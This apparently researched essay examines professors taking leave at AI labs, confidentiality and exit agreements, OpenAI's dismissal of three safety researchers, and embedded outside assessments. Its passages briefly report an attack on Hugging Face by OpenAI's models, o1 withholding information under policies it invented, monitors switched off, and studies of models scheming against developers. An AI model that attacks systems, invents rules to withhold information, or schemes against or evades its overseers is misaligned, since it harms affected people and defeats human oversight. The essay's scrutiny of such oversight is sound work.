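In 2021, 6.6 percent of academic AI researchers under 40 left for industry, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 40 or over. The median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37 over the two decades, while in universities it stayed at 42.

Across all ages, 3.4 percent of university AI researchers left each year. Akcigit and colleagues found about 12,000 such researchers in the most recent period, which implies roughly 400 departures a year. The other study counted only professors and found 40 departures in 2018. The two counts used different methods, but the difference is large enough to suggest that professors are a small minority of those who leave. Most of the others would have had no permanent post to take leave from.

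The earlier figure of about 70 percent still in industry after five years also comes from this study and covers everyone who left, not just the permanent movers. Some of the remaining 30 percent may have moved abroad, retired or started working for themselves rather than returning to a university.

### What happened to the students left behind

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, traced the 211 AI professors mentioned earlier, who left between 2004 and 2018. They used LinkedIn profiles, which covered about 71 percent of the AI professors at four universities they checked. Of the professors who left, 141 did so completely and 70 kept a university post. By 2018, the professors leaving accounted for nearly 19 percent of all citations to AI professors at their universities, up from around 5 percent in the years to 2011.

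The outcome they measured was start-ups. They looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI companies, and asked whether a university produced fewer such founders after losing professors:

ln(1 + F) = university + year + β · D + φ · rank

F is the number of founders among a year's graduates, and D is the average share of the university's AI professors who left each year in the period before graduation. The university term controls for lasting advantages, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley. The year term controls for changes that affected every university at once, and the last term controls for changes in the computer science department's rank. β was negative, which means that universities that lost more AI professors than usual then tended to produce fewer founders than usual.

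The average university in the sample had seven AI professors. If it lost one more tenured professor over six years, it would be expected to produce about 5 percent fewer founders. That is a small number of people, because the average university produced only two such founders every three years. The departure of untenured professors had no detectable effect.

Gofman and Jin tested whether something else had caused both the departures and the decline in AI start-ups. A university in financial trouble, for instance, might lose professors and also teach its students badly. They counted start-ups in other kinds of information technology from the same universities and found no decline. They could also largely rule out trouble in the local economy, because 87 percent of the AI founders had started their companies in a different city from their university.

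Gofman and Jin also found that departures four to six years before a student's graduation had the largest effect. For a student who started a doctorate in 2012 and graduated in 2016, that means departures between 2010 and 2012, mostly before the student arrived. Departures during a student's time there had less effect, presumably because the professors had already taught the student something. The effect was also strongest for professors of deep learning, at top departments, and for graduates with a master's or a doctorate. Gofman and Jin conclude that students missed out on specialized knowledge they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

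The tests are good at excluding general trouble at a university but can't exclude trouble confined to its AI group, which might drive away professors and promising students at the same time. To check for this, Gofman and Jin counted doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships, 424 in all, and found no drop in the number enrolling after professors left. But with so few students spread over so many universities, the test could have missed a moderate decline.

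Their results on funding are harder to take at face value. AI start-ups founded by graduates raised 20 percent less early funding if departures of tenured professors had risen fairly modestly before the founders enrolled. For a university with seven AI professors, the same formula implies that a single departure would cut funding by about 60 percent. One professor is unlikely to matter that much, so the direction of this result is more credible than its size. The version published in the Journal of Finance (Gofman and Jin, 2024) reports the same overall pattern.

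None of this shows the effect of a leave. The 70 professors who kept a university post counted as departures, as did the 141 who didn't, so the results don't show whether keeping a post helped. The timing suggests that the length of a leave may matter. If the harm falls mainly on students who never overlap with the professor, a year or two away should do a doctoral program little harm, because most students will be there before or after the leave. A four-year absence could do more harm because it covers most of a doctorate.

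### If 20 professors go on leave

No study has measured how many professors return from leave at AI companies. A low estimate is 30 percent, which assumes that everyone in the census study who was no longer in industry had gone back to a university. That group includes people who resigned.

The cases in earlier sections suggest a higher rate, though the sample is tiny. Excluding Kaplan, five professors have a fairly clear outcome, and three of them (60 percent) returned, if Barak's part-time return counts as a full one.

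Suppose that 20 professors who work on safety all go on leave for two years at the same time. Each normally takes on one new doctoral student a year, takes on none while away, and either returns full-time or never returns. Their universities don't replace those who never return. If none of the 20 had gone on leave, they would have taken on 200 students over ten years.

| | 30 percent return | 60 percent return | All return |
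|---|---|---|---|
| Professors back after two years | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| New doctoral students over ten years | 48 | 96 | 160 |

The group takes 40 fewer students because of the leave itself. It takes another 64 or 112 fewer because some researchers don't return, so even at the higher return rate it takes fewer than half the students it would have taken without the leave. The assumption about replacement matters most. If every university immediately hired another safety researcher for each vacant post, the total would be 160 however many of the original 20 came back.

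In a large field, a department could find replacements, or other professors could take the extra students. That is harder when candidates are few and companies are trying to hire them too. If, hypothetically, 100 professors in the world supervised doctorates in AI safety, losing 14 of them would noticeably shrink the next generation of researchers.

But professors who stay at a company usually keep doing research, and if it is safety research, the field hasn't lost them. They can also train junior colleagues there. Their move still reduces the number of people trained where a company doesn't choose the research questions.

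### Doctoral students whose supervisor is away

Arrangements for students vary by professor. Aaronson kept advising his students, Barak now takes new ones only jointly with a colleague, and Bowman stopped taking new students. Two Toronto students worked with Grosse at Anthropic.

Students sometimes follow a professor into industry permanently. When Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, went from Toronto to Google in 2013, two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, went with him.

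Gofman and Jin checked whether graduates founded fewer companies because many had taken jobs with their former professors. If so, the decline should have been largest among students who knew the professor, but it was largest among those who arrived later. Graduates also didn't found fewer companies when their former professors' start-ups had just raised money and could afford to hire. These results make it unlikely that enough students followed their professors to explain the decline, but the evidence is indirect because Gofman and Jin didn't record where the students went.

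When Gofman and Jin left out founders with a master's degree, a professor's departure in the three years before graduation no longer had a significant effect on how much money the remaining founders raised. This is somewhat reassuring for students near the end of a doctorate, but founders are an unusual group, and the result doesn't show whether other students finished later, changed topics or gave up.

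A dual appointment lets a professor keep training graduate students, but professors disagree about whether such appointments have become rarer since ChatGPT's release, according to Fortune (2025). In the census data, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside higher education rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021. Those records omit most consulting and end before competition for AI researchers reached its current level.

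A department may not know whether a researcher's leave is partial or full. Zhang noted that when Koyejo joined Meta in July 2026, it was unclear whether he would keep teaching at Stanford or be away entirely.

### Where the next safety researchers will come from

Between 2011 and 2022, the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 40.9 percent to 70.7 percent, while the share going into academic jobs fell from 41.6 percent to 20 percent, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report*, as relayed by 爱范儿. The 2026 edition found that the latest increase in the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into academic jobs, the Linux Foundation reports. That finding covers only the increase, so most new PhDs could still be going to companies.

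Some students leave their doctoral programs before they graduate. The Information reported that Naomi Saphra, who was about to become an assistant professor at Boston University, received many emails from prospective doctoral students months before the deadline. She planned to consider how likely they were to stay in the program as well as how good they were. This is understandable, since a new professor's career depends on a few early students. But the applicants most likely to leave may also be the most able, so a supervisor who avoids them may turn away the best students.

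Universities are creating AI posts, but not necessarily in safety. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026) reported in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* that Harvard's science departments began at least five such searches in 2026, despite a hiring freeze. Their dean had told them that themed searches were the only way to get new positions in the coming year. The searches are for people who will apply AI to fields such as statistics and the life sciences. A department that needed someone to teach AI safety would have to make its own case for a post, unless one of the new statisticians was interested in teaching it.

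Companies have paid for doctoral places for years. The fellowships Gofman and Jin used to identify strong students included some from Google, Facebook, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Such fellowships keep students at universities while they train, but also let the company meet people it may want to hire early on. Aaronson's group in Austin depends on a three-year foundation grant, and most doctorates take longer than that.

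Philosophy is the clearest exception to the general shortage of posts. Palmer (2026) reports in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* that universities are competing for philosophers who specialize in AI, while the rest of the humanities job market remains bleak. This demand helps doctoral students who write about what language models believe, but it means Illinois would have to compete with other universities to replace Levinstein.

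## What researchers on leave may publish and say

A professor who returns from an AI company knows things that other academics don't, but may not be free to use them. The contracts that frontier labs sign with visiting professors are mostly private. Technology companies commonly use terms like these, though the details vary:

| Term | How long it usually lasts | Possible effect on later university work |
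|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Often indefinitely for trade secrets | The professor can't use unpublished results in reviews, lectures or papers |
| Ownership of inventions | The company permanently owns what the professor invents for it | Continuing a project may require the company's permission |
| Publication review | As long as the professor is writing about company work | The company can delay or block a paper, even after the leave |
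| Non-disparagement clause | As long as the contract specifies, sometimes for life | The professor can't criticize the company |
| Company shares | Until the professor sells them | The professor has a financial stake in the subject |

Confidentiality can shape what people write years later. In October 2026, Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior job at Anthropic, published *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, which covers late 2022 and early 2023. He explains that he favored emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them didn't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements (Vendrov, 2026). The piece describes what it felt like to work there but includes little about how the company tested its models.

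Reviewing papers is harder because a researcher may know relevant results that she can't disclose. Suppose a conference asks a returned professor to review a paper on detecting deception in AI models. During her leave, she saw the same method fail on a larger, unreleased model at the company. She can ask for tests on larger models or decline the review, but she can't tell the conference why.

A university and a company can both claim an invention when a professor has signed agreements with each. In Stanford v. Roche, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011, a Stanford researcher had promised to assign his inventions to the university. He then visited a biotech company to learn a technique and signed a form that assigned his rights to the company immediately. Stanford lost, in part because he had only promised it a future transfer.

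Shares tie a professor to the company's success. Employees usually earn them gradually, and own them only once they vest after a set period. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he quit Anthropic in September. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. He had joined in May, so his first options would apparently have vested about six months after he started. On similar terms, a professor would return from a one-year leave with a stake in the company.

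Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. That makes it easier for a returned professor to sell their shares and end the conflict of interest. Pledging the shares to charity is less of a solution, because someone who has made that pledge still has a reason to want the price to rise. Vendrov recalls a recruiter asking whether he wanted to pledge two thirds of his equity.

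### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quoted, it barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned and was probably worth millions of dollars.

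The ban covered opinions based entirely on public information. Piper read it to mean that a former employee couldn't call a published OpenAI paper low-quality, according to Whistleblowers Blog. A professor bound by that clause could not have written a negative review of the company's work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit that April, told reporters he had given up his equity to avoid signing, according to Futurism. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. But Vox then obtained documents showing that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, Gizmodo reported, though Altman may not have read them closely.

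On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A mutual clause also stops the company from criticizing the employee. That July, OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees, according to a letter from Warren and Trahan (2024). It isn't clear whether this included mutual clauses.

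In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's agreements with employees. According to Warren and Trahan's letter, the whistleblowers alleged, among other things, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to waive rewards meant for whistleblowers. Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for the revised agreements and for the number of employees who had requested such consent.

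Aaronson left OpenAI after it had withdrawn the clauses, and he was a contractor with no equity to lose.

### The terms in 2026

OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns, dated January 2026, covers employees, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company, so it would apply to a visiting professor. People it covers may report a concern to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first, and OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. The policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct.

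A professor could therefore take a safety concern to a congressional committee but not to a journalist, a journal editor or a colleague. European Union law is somewhat broader and can protect someone who goes public if, for example, the company or the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or the danger is imminent. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy also covers former employees where the law requires it, while the policy's general definition mentions only people who currently work for OpenAI. A professor who has returned to an American university would probably have to rely on the law and their own contract.

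AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish such policies. It had evaluated the previous version and sent OpenAI its findings, so it was partly judging changes it had asked for.

Less is public about Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose standard exit terms are not established. The Information reported that OpenAI's update followed similar steps by Anthropic. It added that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require whistleblower protections, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against this kind of law because such laws might expose trade secrets. Coxon and Vendrov have written or spoken publicly about working at Anthropic. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a June 2024 open letter in which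 some Google DeepMind employees joined OpenAI staff in complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

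Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but never put that reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

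A week after the firings became public, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

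Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she was given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny telling The Information about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor.

OpenAI disputed their version, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't specify the acts or link the firings to METR.

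The main disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. Settling it would require seeing the rules in force at the time and the messages the researchers sent, neither of which is public. The researchers have given a more detailed account, but they also have their reputations to defend. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but this leaves the remaining staff unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator. According to the letter, some are now afraid to speak.

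None of the three is known to have been on leave from a university, but a professor could easily get into similar trouble, because academics routinely discuss unfinished work with people at other institutions. OpenAI's policy protects reports of concerns to public authorities, but METR isn't a public authority, so that protection doesn't clearly cover conversations with METR. A professor would do well to get written rules on who counts as an approved outside contact. A professor who was dismissed would still have a university income, but would also still be bound by the duty of confidentiality.

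### Do company ties change the research?

Companies can influence research by deciding which questions their staff work on and which answers to publish. In late 2025, people who spoke anonymously to Wired said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. They said it preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. These accounts concern economic research, so they are only indirect evidence about safety research.

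Suppose a company's economists finish 20 studies, and half of them find that AI harms workers. The company publishes all 10 favorable studies but only four of the others. Readers see 14 studies, 71 percent of them favorable, although every economist reported the results honestly.

Frontier labs publish some unflattering safety results. OpenAI reported that o1 sometimes withheld information because of policies it had invented, and Anthropic published the Bowman experiment, in which people working with its model were often certain of wrong answers. But neither finding threatened a product the way a watermark might. Even the absence of Aaronson's watermark paper isn't evidence of suppression, since he blames himself for not writing it.

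The evidence on topics is weak too. Barak's newest papers are about OpenAI's models, while Duvenaud wrote about gradual disempowerment after he left Anthropic. Company influence could explain both, but so could people choosing jobs that suit what they want to study. The census study found that researchers who left for industry published far fewer papers, but it didn't examine what the papers concluded.

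A better test would compare papers the same professors wrote before, during and after a leave. Readers who didn't know where the authors worked could judge how favorable each paper was to the company. Comparing company researchers with academics at a single moment can't show whether the company influenced what its researchers wrote, because people who join Anthropic probably already thought better of it than those who refused.

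Drug trials funded by the manufacturer reach favorable conclusions more often than other trials do, which gives some reason for concern about research at AI companies. Researchers outside a company can at least repeat many experiments on its released models, making false claims about those models easier to catch, but they can't do this for models it never released.

### Are former insiders better critics?

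Defenders of these leaves can reply that a professor who has worked at a company will understand its failures better than one who has only read its papers. Aaronson's account of the watermark supports this. Anyone could see that ChatGPT's text had no watermark, but he could explain that OpenAI's leaders had mostly worried about the risk to the product. His defense of the safety staff also drew on two years of working with them.

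Conversations with safety researchers, including some he had while at Anthropic, helped lead Duvenaud to the idea of gradual disempowerment, but the argument relies on history and economics that anyone could study. He has said little in public about particular decisions at Anthropic.

Neither man has been as harsh as Leike and Coxon, who quit in protest, or the three researchers OpenAI fired. None of those five is known to have been a professor. So there is little sign that the right to return to a university produces the boldest critics, perhaps because professors whose leave ends on schedule usually have less to be angry about.

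Two professors who fully returned to their universities are too few to show whether inside experience generally makes academics better critics, but their cases suggest that the benefit depends on what a professor is free to explain. Aaronson could discuss a commercial decision about his own project, but a professor who had found a serious flaw in an unreleased model might be unable to describe it, even though it would be much more important.

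### What disclosure can fix

Disclosure helps people decide how much weight to give a professor's opinion. An editor can choose another reviewer, and a legislator can invite a second witness with no ties to the company. A disclosure that reads only "formerly at Anthropic" omits more useful facts, such as whether the professor still owns shares or hopes to go back, whether the company reviewed the paper, and whether a contract limits criticism.

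A professor who had signed OpenAI's old exit agreement couldn't have disclosed it, because acknowledging the agreement would have violated it. A confidentiality agreement can still prevent a witness from explaining what they left out of their testimony.

Some conflicts need more than disclosure. A professor can sell the shares or decline to review the company's papers, but neither step recovers research that the company never published. In the example of the 20 studies, readers could know every author's employer and shareholdings without knowing that six studies were missing. A professor's best chance of preventing this is to negotiate the right to publish before the leave begins. Some outside assessors negotiate the same right.

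## Access to a lab without becoming its employee

A professor can also study a frontier lab's unreleased models while working for someone else. One way is a secondment to a government body that tests such models. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to admit embedded assessors, who examine a company's models and practices from inside while employed by another organization.

### Academics at the UK AI Security Institute

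The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In September 2023 the taskforce named Yarin Gal, who runs a machine learning group at Oxford, its research director. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, helped plan its research before the government's AI summit that November. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had also worked at Google DeepMind, became a research director soon afterwards.

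| | Gal | Krueger | Summerfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | September 2023 | Autumn 2023 | By 2024 |
| Who paid | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Length of stay | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| University post | Kept at Oxford | Moved from Cambridge to Montreal in 2024 | Kept at Oxford |

In a standard British secondment, the university keeps paying the researcher's salary, then bills the government department for it. It isn't established whether these three had that arrangement. Gal and Summerfield kept their Oxford posts, so their position was similar to Barak's, except that they went to a government instead of OpenAI. Krueger returned to academia at a different university and coauthored *Gradual Disempowerment* with Duvenaud and others.

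The UK AI Safety Institute started without legal power to demand a model or stop a release. Leading companies agreed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was voluntary, and Politico reported the following April that most had not yet done so. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Someone on secondment to the institute could therefore see unreleased models from competing companies, which a professor on leave at one of those companies can't do.

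Government testers' influence depends on whether companies act on their findings. Anthropic gave testers early versions of its safeguards, and said in 2025 that one attack they found had led it to redesign the system instead of just patching the flaw. Anthropic was free to ignore the finding, but the redesign is a bigger effect than most of the professors on leave are known to have had.

Companies' secrets also limit what the institute can publish. In May 2024 it released test results showing that the safeguards on five models were easy to get around, but it didn't name the models. Its academics seem to have more freedom when they don't need confidential information. In 2025, Summerfield and several colleagues published a paper comparing research on scheming AI models to the overexcited studies of ape language in the 1960s and 1970s. Frontier labs and the institute itself do some of the research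 on scheming.

### The promise of September 2026

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But until recently, outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside a company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and nobody can check those by testing the model alone.

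That September, the leaders of frontier labs called for slower AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the access its employees have. On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles include time for OpenAI to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it's harder to justify for a finding about how a company makes decisions, since publishing it puts nobody at risk.

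### The terms of the pilot

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI models. Goodfire is a company that specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Not established | Not established | Six weeks from early December |
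| Team | Six people | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Who pays | Not established | Not established | Not established | No payment from OpenAI, which covers compute and equipment |
| Access | Selected models, saved versions, training records, monitoring and staff | The inner workings of models | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and safety documents |
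| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | After redaction by OpenAI | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for this kind of access. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.

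Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Access to unreleased models is one of the main reasons to embed outside researchers in a lab. Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models.

Transluce will give the complete report to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to delay a release. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

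Apollo has somewhat different terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo explain its working conditions and their limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the pilot.

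The restrictions on talking to staff are tighter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells someone from Apollo that the company switched off a monitor for two weeks during training. If OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing it with the engineer in any depth. Apollo can't publish the engineer's account unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from monitoring records it is allowed to see. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. An engineer who had seen OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October might decide not to tell Apollo.

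The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is meant to stop people from moving too quickly between a company and the body that assesses it. Without one, an assessor hoping for a job at OpenAI would have a reason to write a lenient report. The length of these periods is not established.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to make training safer, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

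### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Interviews matter, she said, because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. Transluce's description of its own terms supports her complaint about narrow access, since Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

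Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also says the pilot fulfills commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

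The dispute sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had announced a much broader plan, which included checking whether models tried to undermine their developers while OpenAI used them internally. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Meinke may have been describing only the first of Apollo's two stages, but even then the other questions would remain open for months.

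Starting small is reasonable for OpenAI, since a stolen model or a leaked security flaw could do real harm, but it isn't what Altman promised. The better test will come in early 2027, when Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access. The two sides haven't settled the details.

### Leave, secondment and assessment compared

| | Leave at a company | Secondment to a government body | Embedded assessment |
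|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The company, usually | The university, normally, with the government reimbursing it | The assessing organization |
| Access | Internal models, tools and colleagues, as far as the job requires | Whatever companies agree to share, but from several of them | Models, records and people named in an agreement |
| Influence on decisions | Direct, if the company adopts the work | Advice to companies and ministers | Findings for the company, and in Transluce's case its board |
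| Freedom to publish | Company review, under mostly private contracts | Government approval, with company secrets left out | An independent report, with redactions the assessor may describe |
| Return to independent work | The university post is kept for a limited time; confidentiality and shares may remain | The university expects the person back; no company shares from the job | The assessor never leaves an independent employer, but cooling-off periods may limit later moves |

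A company job is still the best choice for a researcher who wants to build something. Barak helped develop a training method that OpenAI used on its models, which an assessor with six weeks and a list of approved documents could hardly have done. Employees also learn a lot from ordinary conversations, which is why Von Arx cares so much about Slack.

An outside assessor can report bad news about a lab more easily than a professor on leave there can. Transluce and Apollo can't publish everything they find, but they can say that OpenAI withheld something and explain why it matters. The professor would need an unusually permissive contract to do the same.

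The board committee is a valuable audience for assessors because it can delay a release. Assessors are also better protected than Mądry was, because Altman can't reassign someone who works for Transluce. But OpenAI could decline to invite Transluce back.

The main weakness of both outside routes is that the companies decide who gets access next time, so an assessor hoping for a larger project in 2027 has a reason to soften its criticism. Apollo's complaints in the middle of its own pilot show that at least one group is willing to risk losing access. Government institutes have a similar problem where testing is voluntary, but their public funding doesn't depend on any one company's cooperation.

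### Can a professor become an embedded assessor?

University researchers currently can't get this kind of access to OpenAI directly, because all four of its agreements are with specialist organizations rather than universities. A professor would have to join one of the four, and would also need OpenAI's approval to join a team like Transluce's. A computer scientist who had just spent two years on leave at OpenAI would know where to look for problems, but would also have the kind of conflict of interest that screening and cooling-off periods are meant to guard against.

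Joining an assessor is realistic for some academics. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cofounded Transluce in 2024. The short stays may also fit around a university job better than a company post. Six weeks of full-time work is 30 working days, which a University of California professor could in principle fit into the 39 days of outside work allowed each academic year. Four months with Apollo would be nearly 90 days and would normally require leave. A professor who took no salary from the assessor might be able to use a sabbatical at full pay, since the university's main objection is to outside income.

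Researchers who stay on campus can get money and computing time more easily than internal access. Batycka (2026), in *OpenAI Is Paying Researchers to Find What Could Go Wrong*, describes an OpenAI fellowship running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, or about $81,000 over the 21 weeks, along with about $15,000 of compute a month and advice from OpenAI researchers. They don't get access to the company's internal systems, so the fellowship helps with the shortage of compute at universities but not with questions that require an unreleased model.

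Anthropic has run a similar fellowship, in which researchers mostly work with public models. Both companies have also given academics free credits for their released models. The UK institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, launched in 2025 with grants of up to £1 million. A professor could use such a grant to study how deception develops in a model with published weights and training data, and could publish the results without needing anyone's permission. They would still have to wait for METR's report to find out whether the same thing happens in OpenAI's largest training run.
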